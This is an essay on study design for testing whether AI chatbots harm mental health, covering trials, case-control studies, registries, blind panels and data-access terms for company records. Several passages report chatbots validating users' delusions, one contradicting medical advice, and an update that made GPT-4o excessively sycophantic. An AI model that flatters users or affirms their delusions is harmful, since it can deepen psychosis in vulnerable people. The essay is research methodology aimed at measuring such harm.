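If none of 2,165 people in a trial has a psychotic episode, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 1 in 720. Among a billion users, that rate would mean about 1.4 million episodes, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000. The trial's result is compatible with both. Adjusting for starting scores let the team halve the size of the loneliness trial, but it doesn't help rule out rare harms. If a group of 1,104 people has no cases, the limit rises to about 1 in 370.

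A trial big enough to test whether chatbots cause psychosis would be impractical. Some people become psychotic without using a chatbot, so researchers would have to compare rates. If 1 in 10,000 people in the control group had an episode and chatbots doubled the risk, the trial would need about 235,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $300 per recruit, the two groups would cost about $140 million. Researchers would also have to exclude the people at highest risk, and the trial's safeguards would prevent many of the cases they wanted to count. Trials of suicide risk would have the same problems.

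### The evidence so far

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles, only seven of which concerned "AI psychosis". Six of the seven were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on simulated users. The review found little or no research on how often chatbots' safety failures occur in mental health settings or how they affect users. It excluded research on benefits and did not assess the quality of the articles, so it identifies suspected harms but cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The search ended in November 2025, before the first sizeable sets of cases appeared.

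One set of reports came from the Human Line Project, a support group that invited people to report harm through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of all the reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide.

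These reports show that some people associate very serious harm with chatbots. Like the stories that Fairplay invited, they cannot show how common such harm is or what caused it, as Morrin and colleagues acknowledge. The questions may also have shaped the answers. The form for relatives asked whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said the AI was conscious. Isolation was among the most common outcomes, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme. The form did not ask about recovery, so it means little that only eight of the 185 reports mentioned it.

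The raters also found some of the most important facts hard to judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 1.00 for death by suicide and 0.52 for delusions, but only 0.35 for whether this was the person's first mental illness. Testing the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic requires knowing which patients were healthy before.

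Two of the study's authors, Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, declare OpenAI funding for unrelated research, and a third, Etienne Brisson, runs the Human Line Project. Researchers at King's College London coded the reports independently, and the group received no fee. The study had ties to both sides, but it was not an adversarial collaboration.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at one American medical centre instead of recruiting volunteers. They found 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700, in whom chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. Of the 28, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. But the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and that it had amplified existing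 symptoms in 18.

The true number could be higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about AI in their notes. It could also be lower, because a clinician's suspicion does not prove that the chatbot made anything worse. Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of all users in a single week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues nevertheless say that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's.

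OpenAI's figure would amount to 630,000 people a week if applied to the 900 million weekly users that Morrin and colleagues cite for ChatGPT. The figure depends on the company's own automated classifier, which no outsider has verified. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000, about 70% of the 630,000 would be false alarms. It could also miss people whose delusions sound reasonable. Even a perfect classifier would not show whether the chatbot had caused the symptoms.

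### Comparing chat histories

A case-control study avoids the problem of rarity by starting with people who have already become ill. Researchers recruit patients with a first psychotic episode (the cases) and similar people without one (the controls), and then compare what happened in their earlier conversations with chatbots. Suppose that a chatbot had endorsed a strange belief for 20% of the cases and 10% of the controls. The odds ratio would be:

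(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25

Because psychosis is rare, an odds ratio of 2.25 would mean that people whose chatbots endorsed such beliefs had a little over twice the risk. A study with about 200 cases and 200 controls would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, while the trial would need 470,000 participants.

Skeptics will object that the illness may have come first. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may ask a chatbot about hidden messages, and the chatbot can endorse a strange belief only if the user expresses one. A clinician who has not read the chats should therefore estimate when the symptoms began, and the main analysis should use only conversations from before that date. Because symptoms often begin gradually, it may be better to compare people who expressed similar odd ideas. If those whose chatbots agreed became ill more often than those whose chatbots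 expressed doubt, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to illness that was already present.

Skeptics and proponents will probably disagree most about the choice of controls. Skeptics will want controls who used chatbots for as many hours as the cases. Proponents can reply that long hours may be part of how the harm occurs, through lost sleep and isolation, so matching on hours would hide the harm. The team could match cases and controls on their chatbot use a year before the case's illness began, and preregister a second analysis that also adjusts for later use.

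Both sides should want complete chat histories. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article that Morrin and Pollak co-wrote, argues that users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks and rarely reach a single tipping point. A few alarming screenshots cannot show this gradual change, and they leave out any chatbot replies urging the person to see a doctor.

### Before and after a model change

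When a company suddenly changes a chatbot, millions of people receive a different product on a date they did not choose. Researchers can compare the rate of illness before and after, using people whose chatbot did not change to allow for seasons and news coverage:

effect = (after − before, changed chatbot) − (after − before, unchanged chatbots)

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, an interrupted time series, to study 30 changes to AI companions, including shutdowns and the removal of features. Language related to anxiety, stress, grief and suicide increased immediately in related Reddit communities. Part of the increase may come from how the team chose the changes. A change qualified only if there was a documented negative reaction to it, unless users had lost the companion completely. The study also measured language, not diagnoses, and distress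 at losing a companion is a different harm from any caused by using one.

For delusions, the obvious change to study is the April 2025 update that OpenAI admitted had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Most of the reported harms in Morrin and colleagues' data began between April and September 2025, but the reporting form opened that August, when recent events were fresh in people's minds, and more people were using chatbots. Bergson and colleagues similarly note that 24 of their 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period made up 57% of the time they searched, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

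Hospital admissions would be better evidence, but a brief change would be hard to detect. Suppose a region has 100 new cases of psychosis a week, 10 of them among users of one chatbot, and an update doubles those users' risk. The weekly total would rise to 110, which is within normal random variation. Researchers would need about 16 weeks of data from before the update and 16 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

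A company could provide much stronger evidence by randomising the order in which users receive an update. The impossible trial would need 470,000 people, about 0.05% of ChatGPT's weekly users. With users' consent, researchers could link each person's place in that order to their health records. The joint team should use only updates that the company already plans to release and has no reason to consider more dangerous. The team could then learn whether one version is safer than another.

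### A registry with fixed entry rules

A joint registry, or standing record of cases, should include every first psychotic episode at the participating hospitals and every suicide in the participating coroners' districts, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot. This would avoid the selection bias of the Human Line Project's form, which people choose whether to fill in. Staff would ask every patient or family the same questions about chatbot use, including whether a chatbot had helped.

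That last question matters because a small proportion of users credit an AI companion with preventing a suicide attempt, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda. A registry of deaths cannot count people who survived, so the agenda proposes following high-risk young people, such as adolescents leaving a psychiatric ward, and frequently measuring their chatbot use and suicidal thoughts. Such a study can be much smaller than one of the general public. If 10% of these adolescents attempted suicide within a year, a study of 1,000 would include about 100 who did.

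### Judging cases blind

A panel with members from both camps should decide separately which patients had delusions and what their chatbots did. Some members would read medical notes, with every mention of AI removed, and judge whether and when each patient became psychotic. Others would read the chats without knowing whether the user became ill or which company made the chatbot. The arbiter would then match the two sets of judgments.

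This stops knowledge of a user's later illness from affecting how proponents read the chats. As in a trial, the errors that remain usually make harm harder to find. In the example above, if the panel recognises 70% of the histories in which a chatbot endorsed a strange belief and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the odds ratio falls from 2.25 to about 1.5.

Expertise alone will not make the panel accurate. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four AI models on eight scales. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and did not know which model wrote each answer. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Disagreement was among the widest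 on answers about suicide and hallucinations, although the average gap was only slightly larger than for answers about attention deficit disorder.

The scale for whether an answer made the AI's limits clear had the lowest reliability. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 out of 5 because those answers did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different but legitimate clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a judgment none of them holds. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference split almost evenly when the team polled them.

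A joint panel can avoid some of this disagreement by asking narrower questions. For example, "Did the reply state that it came from an AI?" has a factual answer, even if experts disagree about whether the reply should have said so. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test with a narrow, structured set of questions, practising clinicians reached agreement of 0.77. They were rating different material, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement. The panel should test each question on practice cases and rewrite any its members cannot agree on.

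Causation is harder to reduce to simple questions. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who had a drug-induced manic episode. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Both "caused by AI" and "unrelated to AI" would be misleading labels for this case. The panel needs finer categories: main cause, contributor, no apparent role, protective, and impossible to tell. Where the camps still disagree, the team should report both verdicts. If proponents attribute 40 of 200 cases partly to chatbots and skeptics attribute 15, those two numbers are more informative than their average of 27.5.

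### What happened when Meta opened its records

Patients can share their own chats, but only the company knows which version of the model they used, which safety warnings they triggered and how many other people had similar conversations. The closest precedent for a joint team of company and outside researchers is Meta's partnership with academics to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election.

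Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election had unusually strong safeguards. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) explains that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, preregistered the plan, and took no payment. Meta could not block any result. In the paper's experiment, the team paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for one week. The longer break had almost no effect on political polarisation.

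Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, observed Meta's 2020 US election research project for more than 500 hours. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but said in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) that the project should not be a model for others. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta paid for the study, kept the raw data on individual users and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

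Outside researchers also had to know what data to ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects. The recommendation had a possible innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse, but the first headlines were good for the company.

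In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the first four papers as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they did so alone, and *Science* also disputed Clegg's interpretation.

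One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed, ranked by an algorithm, with posts in reverse chronological order, and found 41% less untrustworthy content in the usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, which the experiment's paper did not report. They estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in the usual feed fell by about 24% while the changes were in place. If that reduction had applied throughout the experiment and only to the usual feed, the difference under normal conditions would have been about 22%. The changes covered only part of the experiment, so the true difference probably lies between 22% and 41%.

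Preregistration could not prevent this, because Meta had changed the comparator. Bagchi and colleagues could detect the change only because Meta had released a separate dataset, which it has not updated since 2022.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (July 2026), a paper from the project, reported that users saw relatively little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) objected that the study counted anything the detection system missed as trustworthy. A chatbot company that counts delusional users with its own classifier would likewise count any users the classifier missed as not delusional.

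### Terms for access to company records

Past ties to industry are too common to exclude everyone who has them, so a joint team has to rely on the terms of access. The table compares the terms of the Meta project with those that both camps could require from a chatbot company.

| Issue | Meta project | Terms for a chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Meta paid the research costs but not the academics | The arbiter controls a fund, and the company cannot withdraw money from it |
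| Sample | Meta drew it | The arbiter writes the sampling program and checks the totals against the company's user counts |
| Code | Academics reviewed it, but Meta held the raw data | The arbiter's statistician runs it on individual records in a secure system |
| Publication | Meta could not block results but could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds | Nobody has a veto, and an independent privacy officer may remove identifying details but not findings |
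| Product changes | The paper did not report the emergency changes | The company supplies a dated log of changes to models, memory and safety filters |
| Withheld data | Academics had to ask precise questions | The company lists every type of data it holds and gives written reasons for each refusal |
| Order of papers | Both sides agreed, with guidance from Meta | The team fixes the order before seeing any results |

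An auditor needs to check that the company has handed over everything it promised. One way is to have several hundred consenting users download their own chat histories, then compare these with the company's records for the same people. If 300 histories match completely, the auditor can be fairly confident, by the same calculation used for the trial with no cases, that fewer than 1% of such users' records are incomplete. The auditor should also be able to interview engineers about data missing from the company's list, and the company should promise in writing not to punish anyone who answers.

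Users' privacy is a legitimate reason to limit access, especially when conversations include suicidal thoughts or details about relatives who never agreed to take part. The team can protect privacy without giving the company control. Records should stay in the secure system, software should remove names before anyone reads a chat, and researchers should take only totals out of the system. Participants should consent separately to the use of their chats and their medical records. People who are acutely psychotic may be unable to consent, so the team should wait until they recover or follow the legal rules for consent on their behalf. After a suicide, the family's permission may not be enough to justify reading the chats, because the person may have told the chatbot things they hid from their family.

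Campaign groups that hold records should accept terms equivalent to those for companies. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from its reports before sending them to King's College London, and other researchers need the data controller's approval to get the coded data. Skeptics should be able to check how the group collected and selected the original reports, just as proponents should be able to check a company's sample.

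If a company refuses to sign an agreement giving access to its records, the team can still run the registry and a case-control study using chats that patients and controls donate, but it will lack deleted conversations and reliable information about model versions. The team should publish the terms it offered and the company's reasons for refusing.

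## Analysing the data and publishing the disagreement

Two camps can agree on the participants, the chatbots and the comparator, and still get different results from the same data. Analysts have to decide which loneliness questionnaire to use, how to handle missing answers and what else to adjust for, and more than one choice is usually defensible.

### One dataset, many answers

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 professional soccer players and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not.

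The two highest estimates were very imprecise, and 24 of the 29 were between 1.02 and 1.48. Using the conversion applied earlier to therapy trials, that narrower range still spans about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the 0.10 margin in the joint chatbot trial. Neither the teams' statistical expertise nor their peers' ratings of the analyses explained the spread. Preregistration would not have prevented the spread, because each team could have registered a different plan.

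Before receiving the data, the team leaders rated how likely they thought the effect was. Their ratings correlated only weakly with their results (0.14, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.49). That interval includes 0.26, the average correlation between allegiance and outcome in psychotherapy research, so 29 teams are too few to rule out an influence of that size.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), a larger study, did report that researchers' views influenced their results. It used an earlier experiment in which 71 teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, estimating 1,253 models in total. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support than teams that opposed it. Borjas and Breznau attributed about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five choices, such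 as which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl objected that the coding had effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the link was no longer significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied making a coding error and stood by their conclusions. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, so the result was always likely to depend on a few teams.

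Both sides had tried many analyses. Borjas and Breznau found a significant link in 88.2% of 883 models, using a lenient 10% threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant link in 81 of 84, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Running many analyses evidently doesn't protect against researcher allegiance if one side chooses them alone.

Randomised experiments leave less room for analysts' choices to change the result. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), at least five analysts re-tested one claim from each of 100 published studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of re-analyses, and the rate was 13 percentage points higher for experiments than for observational studies. But only 34% of their estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. In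 the joint chatbot trial, an effect counts as negligible only if the estimate is within 0.05 of zero, so the choice of analysis could easily determine whether it does.

### The dispute over adolescents' technology use

In 2019, Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to report every defensible answer to the question of whether technology use is linked to adolescents' well-being. They used a specification curve, in which the analyst lists all the reasonable combinations of analytic choices, runs each one (a specification) and orders the results by size.

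Their data covered 355,358 adolescents from two American surveys and one British survey. *Improving Transparency*, the version of the study in Orben's thesis, counts 603,979,752 specifications for the British survey alone, of which Orben ran 20,004. The median association was −0.035 in one American survey, −0.005 in the other and −0.032 in the British one. An association of −0.035 means that adolescents who used technology one standard deviation more had well-being 0.035 standard deviations lower. Orben and Przybylski compared the association with the links between well-being and habits such as eating potatoes, and judged it probably too small to justify a change in policy.

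Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who think social media harms teenagers, re-analysed the same surveys in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use is Linked to Poor Mental Health* (2022). They separated social media from other screen time, and girls from boys. The median association between social media use and well-being was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys. The association for girls was stronger than the one between binge drinking and well-being.

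Orben's own results show how much such choices matter. The table gives median associations from the British survey, with girls and boys combined.

| Specifications included | Median association |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Electronic games only | 0.013 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Well-being reported by caregivers | About 0 |
| Well-being reported by adolescents | −0.046 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |
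| Without control variables | −0.068 |

The overall median depends on how many specifications of each kind the analyst lists. Half of the 20,004 specifications used caregivers' reports, and only a sixth covered social media alone. Suppose one of five activities had an association of −0.12 with well-being and the other four had none. The median across the five would be zero.

The control variables, which included closeness to parents and attitudes to school, are harder to judge. If social media causes a girl to quarrel with her parents, and the quarrels make her unhappy, adjusting for closeness removes part of the harm from the estimate. But if girls who already feel distant from their parents are unhappier and use social media more, leaving out closeness makes social media look worse than it is. Parry (2024) uses simulations to show how ignoring such confounders can bias conclusions. A survey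 that measures everything at the same time can't distinguish the two cases.

A joint protocol could have settled several of these choices beforehand. The proponents' claim concerned girls and social media, so the two sides could have given it its own specification curve. They could have agreed on whose reports of well-being to use and how large an association would matter. They would also have needed to name the outcomes for which they expected the association to differ in girls, since *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* later reported a stronger link in girls for depressive symptoms but not for anxiety.

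These surveys could not have shown that social media caused the unhappiness, whatever the protocol. Researchers had also already analysed the data, and Orben notes that nobody can convincingly prove they chose their analysis of a public dataset without knowing what was in it. The two sides could have avoided this second problem by agreeing on their specifications before anyone had seen the next wave of a survey, then testing them on that wave.

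Following the same adolescents over time helps show whether social media use or depressive symptoms came first, but it doesn't settle the argument about how large the association is. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* reports on 1,195 young people in Melbourne. Using social media for more than two hours a day, compared with less than one, was associated with about six more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). The researchers call this increase small, but a parent or a health minister might disagree.

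### Writing the code on scrambled data

In a joint trial, the arbiter can let both camps write and test the analysis code without showing them the results. To do this, the arbiter randomly shuffles the participants' group and site labels in the real data. Each person's answers stay together, so the analysts can look for impossible scores and decide how to handle missing answers, but any difference they see between the groups is due to chance. The arbiter should leave out records of chatbot use, which would reveal who was in which group.

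Shuffling also exposes mistakes. If the team runs the code on 100 shuffled copies of the data, about five should show a significant effect at the usual 5% threshold. If the software counted every participant five times, as may have happened in the first version of the MIT and OpenAI trial, about 38 would show one.

Once both camps have approved the code, the arbiter's statistician runs it on the real data with the groups labelled A, B and C. One arbiter whom Isch and colleagues surveyed also wrote up the results before learning which condition was which. Coded labels protect less well than shuffled ones because someone who expects harm may assume that the loneliest group had the chatbot. Nobody should change the code at this stage except to correct an error.

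### A set of specifications that both sides approve

One preregistered analysis should determine which of the agreed interpretations applies. The other approved specifications then show how much the answer depends on the analysts' choices. In the chatbot trial, two loneliness questionnaires, two ways of handling missing answers and three sets of control variables would give 12 specifications. The team should adjust only for characteristics it measured before assigning people to groups, because the chatbot cannot have affected them. This avoids the argument over closeness to parents.

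Each camp proposes specifications, and the arbiter removes near-duplicates so that neither camp can shift the median by adding many similar analyses. The paper should report the full range of estimates and show how each analytic choice changes them. If the effect is negligible on one questionnaire but not on the other, the abstract should include that result. Claims about vulnerable users need a separate set of specifications.

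Checking alternatives can also explain an old conflict. One of Isch and colleagues' respondents said their team had found that one of its own analytical decisions had partly caused a "drastic contradiction" with the existing model.

### Unplanned analyses and corrections

Both camps will think of new analyses after seeing the results, and they should be free to run them, because some unexpected findings are real. The arbiter can require everyone to work on a server that records every analysis, so that readers can see whether a striking result was one of three attempts or one of 60. Borjas and Breznau had no record of the models their teams tried and abandoned, so they could not tell how the teams had arrived at their final choices.

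Unplanned analyses belong in a separate section of the paper and should not change the agreed interpretation. If one of them suggests that chatbots harm people who live alone, the camps can preregister that claim and test it on new participants.

The agreement should also distinguish errors from choices. This distinction might have narrowed the dispute over the immigration study. An error is code that does not do what the protocol specifies. The team corrects it whichever side benefits, and publishes the results from before and after the correction. Anything else is a choice, and a side that regrets a choice can report the alternative as an unplanned analysis.

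### Conclusions written before the results

Before the arbiter reveals which group is which, the camps should approve a conclusion for every possible result. The trial has five agreed readings for each of two chatbots, which makes 25 combinations, but the arbiter only needs to draft one sentence for each reading. For a negligible effect, the sentence might be "Three months of daily use changed adults' average loneliness by less than 0.10 standard deviations." For some harm, it might be "Daily use made adults lonelier on average, but the effect may be too small to matter."

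The camps can check the wording by imagining the opposite result. If they would describe a rise of 0.07 as making people lonelier, they should describe a fall of 0.07 as making people less lonely, not as "a possible association with improved mood". It is easier to agree on wording while each camp still thinks it may benefit from the stronger version.

### Separate interpretations and a joint press summary

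Under the agreement, the arbiter writes the results and each camp adds its own interpretation. Both camps should check the results for accuracy, then submit their signed interpretations on the same day so that neither can tailor its text to the other's. Each camp should start with the prediction it recorded before the trial, state which results it did not expect, and name a future result that would lower its confidence. Neither camp should include analyses missing from the shared results.

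A press release reaches many people who will never read either interpretation. The University of Oxford's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019) announced Orben and Przybylski's study. The 0.4% was the highest of the three surveys' overall medians, but the median for social media use in the British survey was 0.9%. Although that is still small, "at most" was misleading, and an opponent with the right to check the headline would probably have objected.

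The joint summary should state who took part, what the researchers compared, how large the effect was and whom the trial did not study. It could read, "After three months, adults who used a companion chatbot for half an hour a day were no lonelier than adults who did word puzzles, by any amount that both sides consider important. The trial did not include children or people in crisis." Any university, company or campaign group that signed the agreement should publish the summary unchanged before adding its own comments.

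### Recording whose beliefs moved

The researchers' estimates of the probability of harm before and after the trial will show whose beliefs changed. In the soccer study, the leaders' beliefs correlated at 0.43 with their own results by the time they submitted their final analyses. Silberzahn and colleagues interpret this as rational updating rather than confirmation bias.

After the teams had shared and discussed all 29 results, the correlation between the leaders' beliefs and their own estimates was still 0.41, even though everyone had the same evidence. Some leaders may have had good reason to trust their own method more. But people can also become attached to a result within months of producing it, even if they had no strong view beforehand. The arbiter should therefore also ask a panel of undecided clinicians and officials for their probabilities before and after they read the paper.

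### Signs that a joint study has failed

A joint study has failed if the camps no longer accept the test they designed, or if the published paper conceals what the study found. Continued disagreement alone is not failure. In Clark and Ferguson's exchange, Clark recommends registered reports for joint studies, partly because an explicit plan limits later quibbling about predictions. The original plan also makes most of the following signs of failure easier to detect.

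| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A camp wants to change the main outcome | Before anyone sees results by group, allow the change if both camps agree, and publish the reason. Afterwards, refuse it and report the new outcome as unplanned |
| A camp explains an unwelcome result with a new assumption | Compare it with the explanation the camp gave the arbiter before the trial. If it is new, label it as new and ask for a test that could prove it wrong |
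| A camp redefines the harm or benefit | Print the agreed definition beside the new one, and keep the original verdict |
| A camp disowns the test | Publish its objection with the date on which it approved that part of the design |
| The conclusion is so vague that it would fit any result | Restore the sentence that both camps approved beforehand |
| A camp publicises only its own interpretation or its own site's result | Have the arbiter issue the joint summary again, with a public correction |
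| A camp stops replying | Publish without it once the agreed deadline has passed |

Redefining harm is easy to miss because it can sound like clarification. *Keep your enemies close* warns that open-science rules do not stop researchers from picking definitions that protect their theories. Suppose the chatbot has a negligible effect on loneliness, and a proponent then argues that the real harm is a loss of "authentic connection". That may be a serious concern, but the trial did not measure it, and the proponent's original prediction still failed. A skeptic who responds to a clear rise in loneliness by saying that only a clinical diagnosis counts as harm is also changing the definition to protect a theory.

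A camp that rejects a test it had agreed to may have found a flaw. If a proponent complains after a null result that the chatbot was unrealistic, the arbiter should check whether it differed from the version the proponent approved. If it did, the trial did not test what the camps agreed to test, and this must be disclosed in the paper. Otherwise, the proponent can specify a more realistic chatbot and predict its effects, and a new trial can test that prediction.
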